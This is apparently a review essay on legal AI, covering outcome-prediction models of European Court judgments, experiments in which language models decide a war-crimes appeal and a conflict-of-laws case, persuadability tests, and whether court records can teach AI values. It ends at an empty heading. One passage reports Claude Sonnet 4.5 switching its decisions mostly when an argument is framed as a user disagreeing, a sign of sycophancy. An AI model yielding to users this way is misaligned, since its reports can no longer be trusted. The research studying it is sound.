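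*Shuruk* shares more details with *Wetjen*, including religion and violence in the family. *Suss* is more like *Wetjen* on the point that matters, because in both cases the state stepped in to protect a child from the parents' behaviour. The court rejected the claim in *Wetjen*, and the best simple models predicted the wrong outcome.

Valvoda and colleagues then designed a model that follows the order of the proceedings. One part estimates how likely the applicant is to claim a violation, and another estimates how likely the claim is to succeed if made. If these probabilities are 90% and 40%, the chance of a successful claim is 36%, a failed claim 54%, and no claim 10%, so the model predicts a failed claim. This design raised the best score on failed claims to 24.01 and gave the right answer in *Wetjen*.

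The researchers do not think the new model learned more law. Claims are easy to predict, and the model identifies failed ones by picking out likely claims that the court would probably not uphold. Part of the improvement may also be statistical. Failed claims are rare for any one right, so a separate predictor might seldom give one a probability above 50%, even if it ranked the cases sensibly. Comparing the three possibilities directly reduces this problem. The new model's score for failed claims, 24.01, is still less than a third of its score for successful ones.

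### Which precedents influence a prediction

If judges reject claims by distinguishing precedents, a model that reasoned like them should rely on the same precedents. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tested this by tracing predictions back to the training cases that influenced them. Measuring each case's influence directly would mean removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes. With about 8,000 training cases, the model would have to be retrained about 8,000 times.

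They used influence functions instead, which estimate the change without retraining. For a past case z and a new case z′, the influence is −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). The gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(z′) measure how small changes to the model's weights affect its error on each case, and H measures how the total training error curves as the weights change. A negative result means that giving the past case more weight in training would reduce the error on the new one.

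The researchers compared these influences with two groups of precedents. The narrow group contained the cases the judges cited, and the broad group contained every past case in which applicants claimed violations of the same rights. Within each group, they separated applied precedents, which had the same outcome as the new case, from distinguished ones, which had the opposite outcome.

The highest correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the rankings matched perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. It came from the broad group, for applied precedents in which the applicant had won, so it does not measure agreement with the judges' own choices. For cases that the judges cited, no correlation was above 0.013. Correlations for distinguished precedents were between −0.026 and 0.020 across both groups.

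The correlation for cited cases is very low partly because citations are rare. There were 2,012 citations to applied precedents in which the applicant had won, compared with 643,377 pairs of new and past cases in the matching part of the broad group. With these numbers, even a model that ranked every cited case above all the others would reach a correlation of at most about 0.1. A correlation of 0.013 is therefore weak, but less negligible than it looks.

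Better prediction did not bring the models closer to the court's use of precedent. The least accurate model had an F1 score of 0.64 and an overall correlation with precedent of 0.137, while the most accurate had an F1 score of 0.68 and a correlation of 0.085. More training data did not seem to help the simple models either. The rights with the most training cases tended to have lower correlations with distinguished precedents in which the applicant had lost.

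A model that relies on different cases from the judges is not necessarily reasoning badly, because judges cite cases to justify a decision and leave out many others that would support it equally well. The models were also trained only on facts and outcomes, not on the passages where the court explains why a precedent applies. The experiment is good evidence that predicting outcomes from facts does not by itself teach a model to use precedent as the court does, but it did not test whether training on the court's reasons would.

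### Testing current language models

The classifiers in these experiments are much weaker than the language models of 2026. BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, so in Valvoda and colleagues' experiments it received just the beginning of many fact sections. A current model can process the whole judgment and explain its prediction. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to a current model's accuracy, but facts written in hindsight could still mislead such a model.

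*Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) warns of a further problem with language models, contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test material in training. The European Court publishes its judgments along with summaries and press releases, so the training data of a model asked to "predict" a 2019 decision may contain the outcome several times. The model would then get the answer right by recalling it, without using legal reasoning or surface patterns in the facts.

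Researchers can avoid this by testing a model on decisions made after its training data ends, but the court will still have finalised the facts in those judgments with the outcome in mind. Pairing each new judgment with the summary sent to the government beforehand would deal with both problems.

Requiring an early summary makes the test set smaller. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the court's larger panels decided 762 cases in 2020, and not every case has an early summary. If 200 cases qualified, a model with a long-run accuracy of 70% would usually score between 64% and 76%. A test of that size could distinguish the model from a coin toss, but not from a model that is a few percentage points more accurate.

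Another option is to compare accuracy on decisions from before and after the model's training data ends. A large fall would suggest contamination but not prove it, because the Groningen program's accuracy also fell on later decisions, even though it had learned only from the cases its developers gave it. A more direct check is to give the model only the name of a case and ask for the outcome. If it does well, it has probably memorized the judgment or is predicting the outcome from the country in the name.

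Researchers can also test for surface patterns by changing the applicant's name and the dates, which should not affect the verdict as long as no deadline or age limit depends on them. The country is harder to change, because national law may be part of the case. Kapoor and colleagues also list sensitivity to prompt wording among their concerns, so a test should phrase the same question in several ways.

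*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines whether models have a related weakness, in which their decisions depend on how skilfully each side argues. The study uses 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models of varying skill write arguments for both sides, and other models act as judges. The facts and the law stay the same, so if the decision changes when a better advocate takes over one side, the change must come from the arguments.

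Some change in a model's decisions is desirable, because a judge should respond to better arguments. Suttle and Lillis therefore try to separate the effect of an argument's legal content from that of its rhetoric, and compare the models' decisions with human experts' ratings of the arguments' strength. They also reverse the order of the two sides. Order is legally irrelevant, so any change it causes is an error.

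This design works for split decisions, which cannot supply a correct answer, because it does not need one. It is still exposed to hindsight, because a language model wrote the case summaries from the full text of the judges' opinions. That matters less than in a prediction test, since both advocates work from the same summary.

Experts can also rate the reasons that models give for their predictions. Because the AI graders in Lee and colleagues' experiment were too lenient, lawyers need to check at least a sample of any automatic ratings. The experiment used only Korean judgments, so it does not show whether training on reasoning improves predictions for other courts.

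To find out whether a model learns normative reasoning or surface patterns, researchers could train one model on a court's outcomes and another on its outcomes and reasons, then test both on cases from a different court. The test would need plenty of failed claims, because a model can predict many of the successful ones from their subject matter alone. Experts would also have to exclude cases where the two courts apply different law.

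## How language models decide when precedent and sympathy conflict

Real cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changed a model's prediction. An experiment can change one detail of a case at a time. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn built such an experiment for human judges, and other researchers have since run it on language models. It varies a precedent and how likeable the defendant is, though only the precedent should influence the decision.

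### One appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The original defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army and had supported a Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The main question in his appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his support at the crimes.

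Each judge received one earlier appeal decision as a precedent. Half received *Šainović*, which held that specific direction is unnecessary and so favours affirming the conviction. The others received *Vasiljević*, which held that it is necessary and so favours reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal in public. The resulting four versions of the appeal were otherwise almost identical, so any difference in verdicts beyond chance must come from the precedent or the defendant.

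Neither factor is a perfect test of how precedent or sympathy affects a decision. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. Horvat is a Croat and Vuković a Serb, so the defendants differed in nationality as well as likeability. A judge might also treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intent, although none of the judges wrote that.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 judges, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023), 91 students from elite US law schools followed the precedent and ignored the defendant.

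Thirty-one judges is a small sample, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) also reported no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries who decided an international criminal appeal.

### GPT-4o on the bench

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. These are the percentages of decisions that affirmed the conviction:

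| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent favoured affirming and 76% when it favoured reversal, a statistically significant difference. It affirmed 90% of the time when the defendant was sympathetic and 84% when the defendant was unsympathetic. That difference is not significant, and it runs in the opposite direction to the judges'. GPT-4o's rates differed from the students' by an average of 11 percentage points across the four versions, and from the judges' by an average of 21.

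The contrast with the judges depends heavily on the first row. When the precedent favoured reversal, the defendant's character changed the judges' affirmance rate by only five points. The published figures imply that about ten judges decided the version in the first row and that six of them reversed. Sympathy does not fully explain the judges' votes, because they were twice as likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured reversing it. Posner and Saran call this result anomalous and suggest that the small sample may explain it.

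GPT-4o's 100 runs are repeated samples from one model, so they measure how stable its answers are and cannot be treated as decisions by 100 independent judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

The model resembled the students more in its votes than in its reasons. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 63% for students and 61% for judges. It never discussed policy, such as how a ruling might affect military aid in future wars, but 63% of the students did.

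### Trying to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran also tried to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges by changing the prompt. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm, and it predicted 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. They then told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Its response mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant to his guilt. The defendant's character still had no significant effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared.

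For the version in which the precedent counted against Horvat, Posner and Saran used Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would affirm Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it despite the precedent, and one would be unable to decide. But when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it affirmed every time, even with the philosophies of the two judges it had predicted would reverse. As a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for following the precedent.

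GPT-4o showed a significant sympathy effect only when prompted to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal. Posner and Saran say this prompt made the model more like a human judge. By their description, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges had been more lenient towards him.

### Newer models

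Posner and Saran also ran the appeal on six newer models, each at two levels of randomness. All except GPT-4.1 were closer to the students than to the judges. That comparison understates how closely Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent, because the students had affirmed about 60% of convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal. A model that followed the precedent in every run would have affirmance rates that differed from the judges' by an average of about 58 points and from the students' by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro's differed by 58 to 60 points from the judges' and 33 from the students', so it must have followed the precedent in nearly every run.

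Some of the newer models' decisions did depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both levels of randomness and GPT-4.1 did so at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one level. These effects appeared mainly when the precedent supported reversal. When it supported affirming, the newer models almost always affirmed, whoever the defendant was.

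Posner and Saran suggest that models have a general tendency to affirm. A precedent for affirming would reinforce that tendency and decide the case, while a precedent for reversal would conflict with it and leave more room for sympathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathy cues because it worked from summaries. This is unconvincing because the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

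### Competence, formalism or a habit of affirming

Posner and Saran describe the models as formalists, who apply the law whether or not the result is good. Realist judges also respond to morality, policy and the parties in the case. One could read the models' formalism as simple competence, since the models identified the relevant law and ignored an irrelevant fact.

Posner and Saran agree that GPT-4o was competent but deny that it was a better judge than the humans. Their main argument is that it decided like the students, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. This proves less than they claim, because students may be better at applying a single precedent within an hour and still be worse at most of a judge's work.

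Posner and Saran have a stronger argument that judging well involves more than following precedent. Laws are incomplete, and judges sometimes depart from a rule because applying it would be absurd or unjust. Their example is bail in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will flee. Many judges also consider public safety and the seriousness of the crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. A formalist would say that judges who consider these other factors are undermining the law, but a realist could say they are adapting it to problems that legislators ignored.

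The realist defence works better when a judge refuses to apply an unjust rule than when a judge reverses a conviction because the defendant later became more admirable. But the experiment has no independent measure of a good decision, so it cannot show whether the judges' departures from precedent were wise.

The tendency to affirm is a different kind of problem. Appeal courts affirm most of the decisions they review, and a model trained on legal texts may have learned to expect this. That would be a surface pattern, because the usual outcome of appeals is no reason to affirm a particular conviction. GPT-4o affirmed 76% of the time when the precedent favoured reversal, which fits this explanation. In the same versions of the case, it disagreed with the trial court much more often when it answered as a legal scholar, which also fits. However, Posner and Saran also consider that the model may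 have found the defendant's conduct bad enough to justify a conviction. Gemini 3 Pro's results show little sign of a tendency to affirm.

It is also unclear why the models follow precedent so closely. Posner and Saran suspect that the models learned an idealised account of judging from textbooks and judicial opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges. Another possibility is that developers trained the models to respect the law. The experiment varies the case but not the model's training, so it cannot separate these explanations. It shows that changing the precedent changes a model's verdict, but not that training on decided cases made the model responsive to precedent. A model that had learned only to follow the documents in its prompt might behave the same way. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different material, such as court decisions for one and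 unrelated text for the other, and giving both the four versions of the appeal.

### Rules, standards and a misleading precedent

Judges and models differed even more sharply in a more ordinary dispute. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) asked 61 federal judges which state's law should determine the damages after a car accident. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and similar harms at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed her the full $750,000.

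Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends in the car had lived, as two South Dakota precedents suggested. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

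In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that had been run on judges, repeating each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it only 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic party. GPT-5 did not seem to be recalling the experiment from its training data, since it could not name the study when asked where the materials came from.

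Using two legal tests also showed that GPT-4.1 was taking a shortcut. It always applied the law of the state where the friends had lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, and scored 50%. If the experiment had included only the South Dakota runs, GPT-4.1 would have looked as good as GPT-5.

The judges' score depends partly on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's standard allows exceptions, so a judge who applied the law of the accident's location was not necessarily wrong. One side's lawyers argued that the South Dakota precedents were distinguishable because those disputes spanned several states, while this accident and the injuries happened in one. Judges who accepted this argument received no credit. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) chose the expected law, compared with 22 of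 48 (46%) under South Dakota's standard. The difference between humans and models is therefore smaller where the law is clear, although 13 judges are too few for a precise estimate.

Even so, many of the judges' departures were mistakes. In the South Dakota versions where Kansas law was expected, 17 judges chose Nebraska law, and 9 of them had looked at where the friends lived after the accident rather than when it happened. GPT-4o made the same error in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. In seven of the 21, it also mentioned that Nebraska had no limit on damages, so it may have been avoiding an outcome that seemed unfair to the passenger.

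The experiment provides limited evidence of how models distinguish precedents. The materials included *Peters v. Peters*, a Hawaiian decision that applied the law of the place where the accident happened. GPT-4o mentioned it in 6 of its 21 wrong rulings, apparently relying on a superficial similarity. In a ruling that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 followed the South Dakota precedents and called *Peters* "distinguishable and not controlling". That is the expected result, but the one-paragraph ruling did not explain what distinguished the case.

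Setting aside a decision from another state is also easier than recognising when a local precedent should not apply. None of the eight versions required the harder task, so a perfect score does not show that GPT-5 could do it. A better test would include a version in which both friends had moved to Nebraska only a week before the accident, which would weaken the reason for applying Nebraska law.

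### How much the better advocate matters

A model that ignores sympathy may still respond to something else that should not matter. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that measuring how much a non-legal factor affects human judges does not reveal how much the law affects them, because the remaining variation could come from the law or from other non-legal factors.

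Unlike Posner and Saran, Suttle and Lillis varied how well the lawyers argued. Their experiment on split appeals used four models as advocates and 20 model set-ups as judges. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side of each appeal, so if a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25, the difference between its 75% win rate and an even split.

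Every model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. For each judge's most unequal pair, the range was 63% to 91%. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had followed precedent closely in the war crimes appeal, sided with the more successful advocate in about two-thirds of those trials when it had a larger reasoning budget. Arguments can make more difference in hard cases like these.

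When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, either first or second.

Surprisingly, GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest persuadability scores. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis asked each model for a decision without any arguments, then showed it only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82% of these trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% to 11%. GPT-5-nano's low score therefore probably means it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones when it saw both. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have kept to its own view of the case.

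Some models changed their decisions much more often when the same argument was presented as a user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11% of trials when the prompt included the opposing argument but not the model's earlier answer, and in 55% when the prompt included both, so that the argument read as a user disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful.

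Legal content explains some of the persuasion. Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51% and 68%, although only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself.

Overall, arguments that opened with a precedent did better than those that opened with the text of a law, probably because a side with a strong precedent has a stronger case. They did worse when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro or one version of GPT-5.1. One possible reason is that the judges received only the advocate's description of each precedent, not the precedent itself.

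People disagree about what makes an argument good, so it is hard to say whether the models were persuaded by the right things. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the same argument in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the models did. The models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. Human judges presumably also side with the better lawyer more often than they should, but Suttle and Lillis have not yet run the experiment on them.

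## What court records contain and leave out as a source of values

In the appeal experiments, researchers chose which precedents and facts each model received, but a developer who trains a model on real court decisions has to use whatever records the courts left. Courts write these records for the parties and for later judges, but several legal scholars think they are the best available source of values for AI.

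### The argument for learning from law

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposed treating law as information from which an AI system can learn what people want and how they communicate goals when they cannot foresee every situation. The system can learn this whether or not anyone enforces the law against it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) adds that most other theories of right conduct have no comparable collection of authoritative applications. Philosophers can debate indefinitely whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but a court hearing such a case has to decide it.

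Boeglin's discussion of "reasonable" shows what these applications can add. Suppose someone tells a robot to move boxes across an office and doesn't mention the vase in its path. A reasonable worker would go round the vase, and courts have judged what was reasonable in a wide range of situations. They sometimes find that a common practice was unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held that a tugboat should have carried a radio, although few tugboats did. A model that had learned only what people usually do would get that case wrong.

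*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by Caputo, Boeglin and others, emphasises how courts reach and revise their decisions. Real disputes test what a rule means, judges often have to give reasons, and later courts and legislatures can change the result. In US administrative law, whether an agency's decision is legal depends partly on the reasons the agency gave. AI companies, by contrast, write their own principles and explain a term such as "fairness" with only a few examples.

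The remaining argument is about legitimacy. Boeglin says that in a democracy, law has a better claim to govern behaviour than any rival set of rules, because people with different values contest it through a shared political process. Boeglin concedes that the US system has democratic flaws, including an unelected Supreme Court. He applies the argument mainly to statutes and only partly to judge-made law, so it supports a precedent corpus less strongly. The corpus's legitimacy also depends on people having written it. Nay would let only human institutions set precedents, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that AI systems that help make law could write the rules meant to control them.

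Boeglin also argues that law is easier to learn than ethics because lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is right. The evidence is that US appeal courts affirm over 90% of trial courts' decisions. That rate probably overstates the agreement, since appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions and may affirm decisions they would not have made themselves. A model could also predict more than 90% of these outcomes by always answering "affirm".

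### Turning an opinion into a training signal

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, tried to extract usable lessons from court opinions. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who is legally required to put another person's interests first. Nay started with more than 18,000 US opinions that mentioned a breach of this duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model then divided each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and a "legal reward", which is the court's view of the action. After further filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

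Nay then gave each situation and action to the same OpenAI model and two older ones, and asked them to predict whether the reward was positive or negative. The model that had written the labels did best, and was right 78% of the time in January 2023, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. Current models would presumably do better, but the quality of the labels limits what such a score can show.

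In Nay's example, employees had sued M&T Bank over the investments in their retirement plan. Three of the six steps have a description of the situation that begins "Plaintiffs allege", and all three are labeled "negative" in the eyes of the court. But when a US court decides whether a lawsuit may go ahead, it normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true without finding that they are. If this opinion came from that stage, the court had not yet found that the bank did anything wrong, and a model trained on the labels would learn to treat an accusation as proof. Nay planned to have paralegals check and correct the data.

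### Reasons that justify a result

Even a correctly labelled opinion may not reveal why the judge decided as they did. Judges write opinions to show that the law supports the result, and they need not mention anything else that influenced their decision. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, for example, never mentioned the defendant's character, although it seems to have affected their votes.

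Some evidence of hidden influences is much weaker. The well-known "hungry judges" study reported that Israeli parole boards granted fewer requests as a meal break approached. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* reexamines the study, finds the effect doubtful, and warns against using it to argue for AI in courts.

A good justification might be more useful for teaching values than an honest account of what influenced the judge. If a judge felt sympathy but wrote only about precedent, the opinion still describes the standard that judges think they should meet. A model that learned this standard might apply it more consistently than the judge did. But the record also includes the outcome. If sympathy decided the case and the judge then found legal reasons to fit, a model trained on the opinion and the outcome could learn to construct a respectable argument for a result chosen on other grounds. The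 opinion alone does not show whether the legal reasons determined the outcome or were found afterward.

Posner and Saran point out that published cases also leave out the factual record and usually some of the lawyers' briefs. The judge has already selected the facts that matter, so a model trained on opinions gets little practice at finding them among irrelevant ones.

Many rulings contain no reasons. Engel reports in *The Blank Sheet* that Germany's Constitutional Court gives no written reasons for more than 90% of its rulings and does not publish them. Engel studied the 8,888 rulings from 1998 to 2024 on the court's website and found no clear bias in which cases received reasons, though individual justices' habits seemed to make a considerable difference.

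### Why published cases are unusual

Court records also leave out how judges would have decided the disputes that the parties settled. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample. Trials are expensive, so two sides that agree on the likely result can both gain by settling. They go to trial when their predictions differ enough to outweigh the savings from settling, which happens mostly in cases close to the legal borderline.

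Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. In a borderline case, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The plaintiff expects to gain $50,000 from a trial, less $15,000 in costs, so won't settle for less than $35,000. The defendant expects to lose $16,000 plus $15,000 in costs, so won't pay more than $31,000. No settlement suits both sides, so a court has to decide.

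Now suppose the defendant was clearly careless, and the two sides disagree about how careless by the same amount as before. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 99.9% and the defendant puts it at 97.8%, so the gap between their predictions shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 2. The plaintiff will accept anything above $84,900 and the defendant will pay up to $112,800, so they settle. The percentages are adapted from *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), which explains that a small disagreement about the facts changes the odds greatly near the borderline but hardly at all far from it.

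Close disputes can be far more common among court judgments than among disputes overall. If 10% of disputes are close, and 60% of those reach judgment compared with 5% of clear ones, close disputes will make up 57% of the judgments.

Klerman and Lee conclude that there is strong evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones. In one study, experts reviewed files on medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and those that did not went to trial 23% of the time. Blameless doctors would therefore be overrepresented in a model's training data if it included only trials, and the model might learn that patients' complaints are usually unfounded. The pattern is not universal, since in a study of New York lawsuits the average settlement was almost the same as what plaintiffs could expect to win at trial.

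Priest and Klein also predicted, more famously, that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. One reason is that Priest and Klein thought almost all US cases settled, when only around two-thirds do. In other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or less, so settlement may distort their court records less.

Selective publication can distort the sample further. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, and warned against generalising from a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of disputes.

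Selecting for borderline cases can also help a learner, because they show where a rule stops applying. Similarly, Bench-Capon's networks learned more from claims that failed on a single condition than from ordinary claims. But a model that saw mainly borderline cases might treat every question as having two respectable sides. Developers could correct this by adding clear cases, but they would have to get many of the verdicts from outside the courts.

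### Precedents that courts later reject

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a jury deciding whether to impose the death penalty must not hear how the murder affected the victim's family. In *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), it extended the ban to a prosecutor's remarks about the victim's character. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) concerned a man who had killed a woman and her young daughter. The woman's mother had told the jury that her surviving grandson still cried for them. The Court upheld the death sentence and overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*.

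All three opinions remain available, and pretraining teaches a model to predict the reasons in *Booth* just as it does those in *Payne*. Dating each opinion would help only a little, because the text of *Booth* doesn't include what happened four years later. A useful label would include the fact that the main rule in *Booth* applied from 1987 until *Payne* ended it in 1991.

The label would also have to specify which part of *Booth* the court rejected. *Booth* had separately barred relatives from telling the jury what sentence they wanted, and *Payne* left that rule in place. In 2016, the Supreme Court corrected an Oklahoma court that had treated all of *Booth* as overruled. *Payne* also allowed states to admit evidence about a family's loss but did not require them to, so a label that marked such evidence as "right" would misstate the ruling.

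Lawyers have to check that a case is still "good law" before they rely on it (*LegalBench*, 2023). In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested part of this work by giving five language models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases and asking which cases had been overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete answer for 73% of 236 examples. In one answer about *Payne*, which overruled both *Gathers* and *Booth*, a model named only *Gathers*. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on the 17 examples from before 1882.

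Newer models are probably better at this. The researchers took the labels for these cases from a published list. They excluded precedents that courts have narrowed or discredited without openly overruling them, because the status of those precedents is often unclear, which makes them harder to label.

Dissents need labels too, since databases often store them with the majority opinion. A model that cannot tell the two apart may learn a rejected argument as the law. Dissents are still worth keeping because they often contain the best statement of the other side. In *Payne*, the court later adopted much of what the dissenting judges had argued in *Booth*.

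A precedent can also be unjust without being overruled. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Buck v. Bell*, its 1927 decision upholding forced sterilisation. A label that recorded only legal status would not mark the decision as unjust. Someone would have to add that moral judgment, and the model would then learn that person's values as well as the court's.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* accepts that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. It also warns that a system that chooses which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law, and suggests international human rights as one possible standard for such choices. This standard would exclude the most extreme precedents, but it would not resolve those on which human rights lawyers disagree.

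### Legal verdicts and moral verdicts

A court can apply good law correctly and still give a misleading moral lesson. In most US states, a passer-by who could easily save a drowning stranger has no legal duty to try. If the stranger's family sued, the passer-by would probably win, but a model should not learn from the ruling that walking away was acceptable.

Other outcomes depend on procedure. A court may reject a strong claim because the plaintiff filed it too late or in the wrong court, or could not prove a fact that was true. The European human rights data that T.Y.S.S and colleagues studied mixed outcomes like these with decisions on the merits.

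Boeglin acknowledges that law is much clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do. One suggestion is that an AI system might infer positive values from public spending, for example that society values subsidising local sports teams more than subsidising graffiti artists. Spending is weak evidence of values, because budgets also reflect lobbying and habit.

Boeglin draws on the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which tell officials how to apply them. A law that protects people until they turn eighteen gives courts a clear line, but the reason for protecting them does not disappear at that age. A model that understood this would sometimes be more careful than the law requires. It would need to learn the rule's purpose, but the verdicts show only where the line is.

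*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* responds to the gap between law and morality by treating compliance with law as necessary for good behaviour but not sufficient. This is persuasive, but it changes what a model should learn from each verdict. A finding that someone acted unlawfully would count against the conduct, but a finding that they acted lawfully would not be evidence either way about whether it was right. Ordinary fine-tuning on outcomes does not make that distinction.

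Boeglin also expects most AI systems to act on someone's behalf for the foreseeable future. When the law doesn't cover a situation, a system could follow that person's ethical views or ask them what to do. This works well for choosing a hotel, but less well when the person wants something cruel that the law allows.

Boeglin responds to the objection that the law is flawed by saying that people should reform it for everyone instead of giving AI a separate set of rules. That is a good answer for a system that follows current law, but a model trained on two centuries of opinions may also absorb flaws that reformers have already removed.

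### Learning how judges interpret rules

The most promising reply is that a model could learn legal methods rather than particular outcomes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes several, including analogies with past cases, canons (standard guidelines for reading legal texts) and interpretation according to a law's purpose. An AI system could apply these methods to its constitution when two principles conflict or a word is unclear. The paper cites recent work that used canons and techniques from administrative rulemaking to reduce ambiguity in such principles.

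This would make some defects of court records matter less. *Booth* can still be a good example of how to argue from precedent, although its main rule is no longer law. The large share of difficult cases would be an advantage, because judges explain their methods most fully when the answer is not obvious.

But this reply depends more heavily on whether opinions show how judges actually reason. If judges often choose a method because it supports the result they want, a model could learn to do the same. Such choices are easy because some canons of statutory interpretation point in opposite directions, as the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn showed in 1950 by listing pairs of them. Methods can also conflict, as Sunstein's narrow analogies and Dworkin's search for the best justification do. Developers would still have to decide which method a model should use, which is partly a choice about values.

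### What legal training has been shown to do

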